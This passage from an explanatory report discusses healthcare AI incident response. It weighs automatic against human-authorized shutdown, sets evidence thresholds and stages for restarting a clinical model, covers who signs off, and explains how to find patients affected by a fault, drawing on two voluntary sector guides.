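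Both guides are voluntary, even though the June guide uses "must" for its baseline requirements. Ed Gaudet of Censinet, which sells risk-management software to healthcare organizations, and Samantha Jacques of McLaren Health co-led both guides, with Bill Reid of Google as a third co-lead on the June guide. A company that sells vendor assessments may benefit when hospitals do more of them. This interest does not make the advice wrong, but hospitals should know about it, especially as neither guide reports testing whether its procedures reduce harm.

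A more detailed playbook may follow. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Artificial Intelligence 2026 Guidance Previews* (2025) listed an "AI Cyber Resilience and Incident Recovery Playbook" in a series due by the end of March 2026. The playbook does not appear to have come out yet, but TechTarget's *New HSCC guidance confronts AI cyber risk, champions governance* reported in June that the council would publish more guidance in the coming months.

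### Automatic or human-authorized shutdown

Software can stop a system faster than people can, but it will also stop systems that are working properly. Suppose an agent that orders tests and drugs goes wrong twice a year, and each time places six harmful orders an hour until someone stops it. If stopping it takes half an hour, the agent places six harmful orders a year. A monitor that suspends the agent immediately prevents nearly all of them. If the monitor also suspends the agent on 20 false alarms a year, and one in 20 of those delays harms a patient, it causes one harmful delay a year, so automatic suspension is clearly better in this case.

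The same monitor would be a poor choice for a sepsis score that has been drifting for months. Acting half an hour sooner would prevent almost no harm, and every false alarm would deprive patients of early warnings. Automatic action is therefore defensible when harm builds up faster than a person can respond and the software can put the system in a state safe for the patient.

| Threat | What software may do alone | What a person should decide |
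|---|---|---|
| Drift | Warn the people responsible | Whether to recalibrate or suspend the model |
| Sensor fault in a closed-loop device | Switch to the preset mode | Whether to stop treatment or change to another device |
| Crafted input | Quarantine the case and suspend the agent that read it | Whether to stop the service for other patients |
| Tampered model | Refuse to load a file with the wrong hash | Whether to withdraw a model already in use |
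| Ransomware | Isolate an infected computer that no patient depends on | Whether to shut down the network |

Human authorization can also be too slow. The June guide requires several people to approve any high-impact disabling of an AI system. This protects against an intruder who has stolen one administrator's password and wants to stop every pump. But suppose two people are on call at night and each independently answers within ten minutes 80% of the time. The chance that both answer in time is only 64%, compared with 96% for at least one.

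A hospital can get most of the benefits of both single and joint authority by letting one person order a reversible pause and requiring two people to approve anything that removes a treatment patients depend on. A bedside clinician should always be able to switch one patient's device to its fallback mode. The safety officer and the security lead should each be able to pause a service such as the sepsis score without the other's consent. A small hospital can give this power to the senior clinician on duty.

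The June guide's responsibility chart is less clear about who may stop a system. It makes the head of information security accountable for shutdowns in security incidents and the chief medical officer accountable for shutdowns over clinical safety. When nobody knows whether the cause is an attack, each may wait for the other. The chart gives the bedside clinician no role in shutdowns and lists the patient safety officer only as someone to consult.

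### Evidence for a restart

Restarting a system should require stronger evidence than leaving it on, because switching back also has a cost. In the earlier example, a working system harmed 2 patients in 1,000, a faulty one 12 and the fallback 5, and each switch harmed 1 more. If *p* is the probability that the system is still faulty, restarting is better than staying on the fallback when

12*p* + 2(1 − *p*) + 1 < 5

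which gives *p* < 0.2. The hospital should therefore stop the system when the probability of a fault rises above 40%, but not restart it until the probability falls below 20%. Between the two, it should leave things as they are. This gap also prevents a system from being switched on and off every time a new piece of evidence arrives.

The June guide sets five conditions for a restart:

- Staff have found and fixed the root cause.
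- The model has passed tests against its original benchmarks and on data that represent the period of the incident.
- Clinicians have assessed whether any patients need follow-up.
- The hospital has reassessed the system's risk level.
- The hospital has documented the incident and reviewed the lessons.

Testing on data from the incident is especially valuable because a model can pass its original benchmarks and still fail under the conditions that caused the problem. The requirement to find the root cause is harder to meet because investigators sometimes never find it. After a suspected attack, the hospital should insist on finding the cause before restarting the system, because an intruder who still has access can repeat the attack. After an unexplained fall in accuracy, it could cautiously return the model to use if the model passes current tests and clinicians check its output. For an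 insulin controller, a long search for the cause keeps the patient on a less effective treatment, so replacing the whole device may be better than waiting.

The system should then return to use in stages, going back a stage if it breaches limits agreed in advance. The sepsis score could return as follows.

| Stage | What the score does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden trial | Scores current patients, but staff do not see the results | Inputs are complete, and alerts match confirmed diagnoses as well as before |
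| One ward | Raises alerts, and nurses confirm vital signs before anyone acts | Staff find no unexplained errors |
| Whole hospital | Works as before, with daily checks for a month | Errors stay within the agreed limits |

The hidden trial should last longer than two weeks, because confirmed diagnoses can take 3 to 14 days to reach the data. For software that clears scans, if reviewers find no dangerous errors in 300 cases, they can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. A hidden trial is less informative for an insulin controller, because it can show which doses the controller would have chosen but not how the patient's glucose would have responded.

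### Who signs

The June guide makes the head of the AI program and the hospital's chief lawyer accountable for revalidation after an incident, while clinical leaders are only consulted, which is a weak arrangement for a decision about patient safety. A senior clinician who did not champion the system should sign that it is safe to use and that the fallback still works. After a suspected attack, the head of security should also sign that the intruder no longer has access and that the model file is intact. If either refuses, the system stays on its fallback, and the hospital's leadership has to resolve the disagreement.

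The vendor should supply test results and explain the repair but should not approve the restart, because it has a financial interest in the outcome. For serious incidents, the April guide suggests asking an outside party to confirm that the system is secure. A small hospital may need outside help more often, since one person may run both its IT department and its AI program. It could ask a clinician from a neighbouring hospital to review the evidence.

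### Finding the patients affected

The period to investigate begins when the fault started, which may be months before anyone noticed it. The June guide asks hospitals to identify the patients, the clinical decisions and the time window, and makes the chief medical officer accountable for this work.

If a fault suppressed alerts, the patients most likely to have been harmed are those who had no alert, so the alert log is a poor place to start looking for them. Suppose a changed laboratory code hid white cell counts from the sepsis score for three weeks, and the score was run on 3,000 patients in that time. Analysts should restore the missing counts and rerun the score on all 3,000. If the rerun produces alerts for 90 patients who never had one, clinicians can review those 90 records, starting with patients who are still in hospital. Analysts should list separately the patients whose alerts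 disappear in the rerun, because they may have received unnecessary antibiotics. The hospital should also review patients who became seriously ill while the score was switched off, since stopping it may have delayed their treatment.

This work is possible only if the hospital has kept the inputs, the outputs and the model version that produced them. The six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act is too short for poisoned models, which could remain undetected for a year or more. The June guide has better advice, which is to keep any output that informed a clinical decision for as long as the medical record, along with a copy of every model version the hospital has used.

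The April guide leaves the choice of whom to notify to regulations and hospital policy. Hospitals should tell patients whenever the error could have changed their care, even if the law does not require it. A woman whose scan the software wrongly cleared in March cannot ask for a second reading if she does not know that software did the first one.
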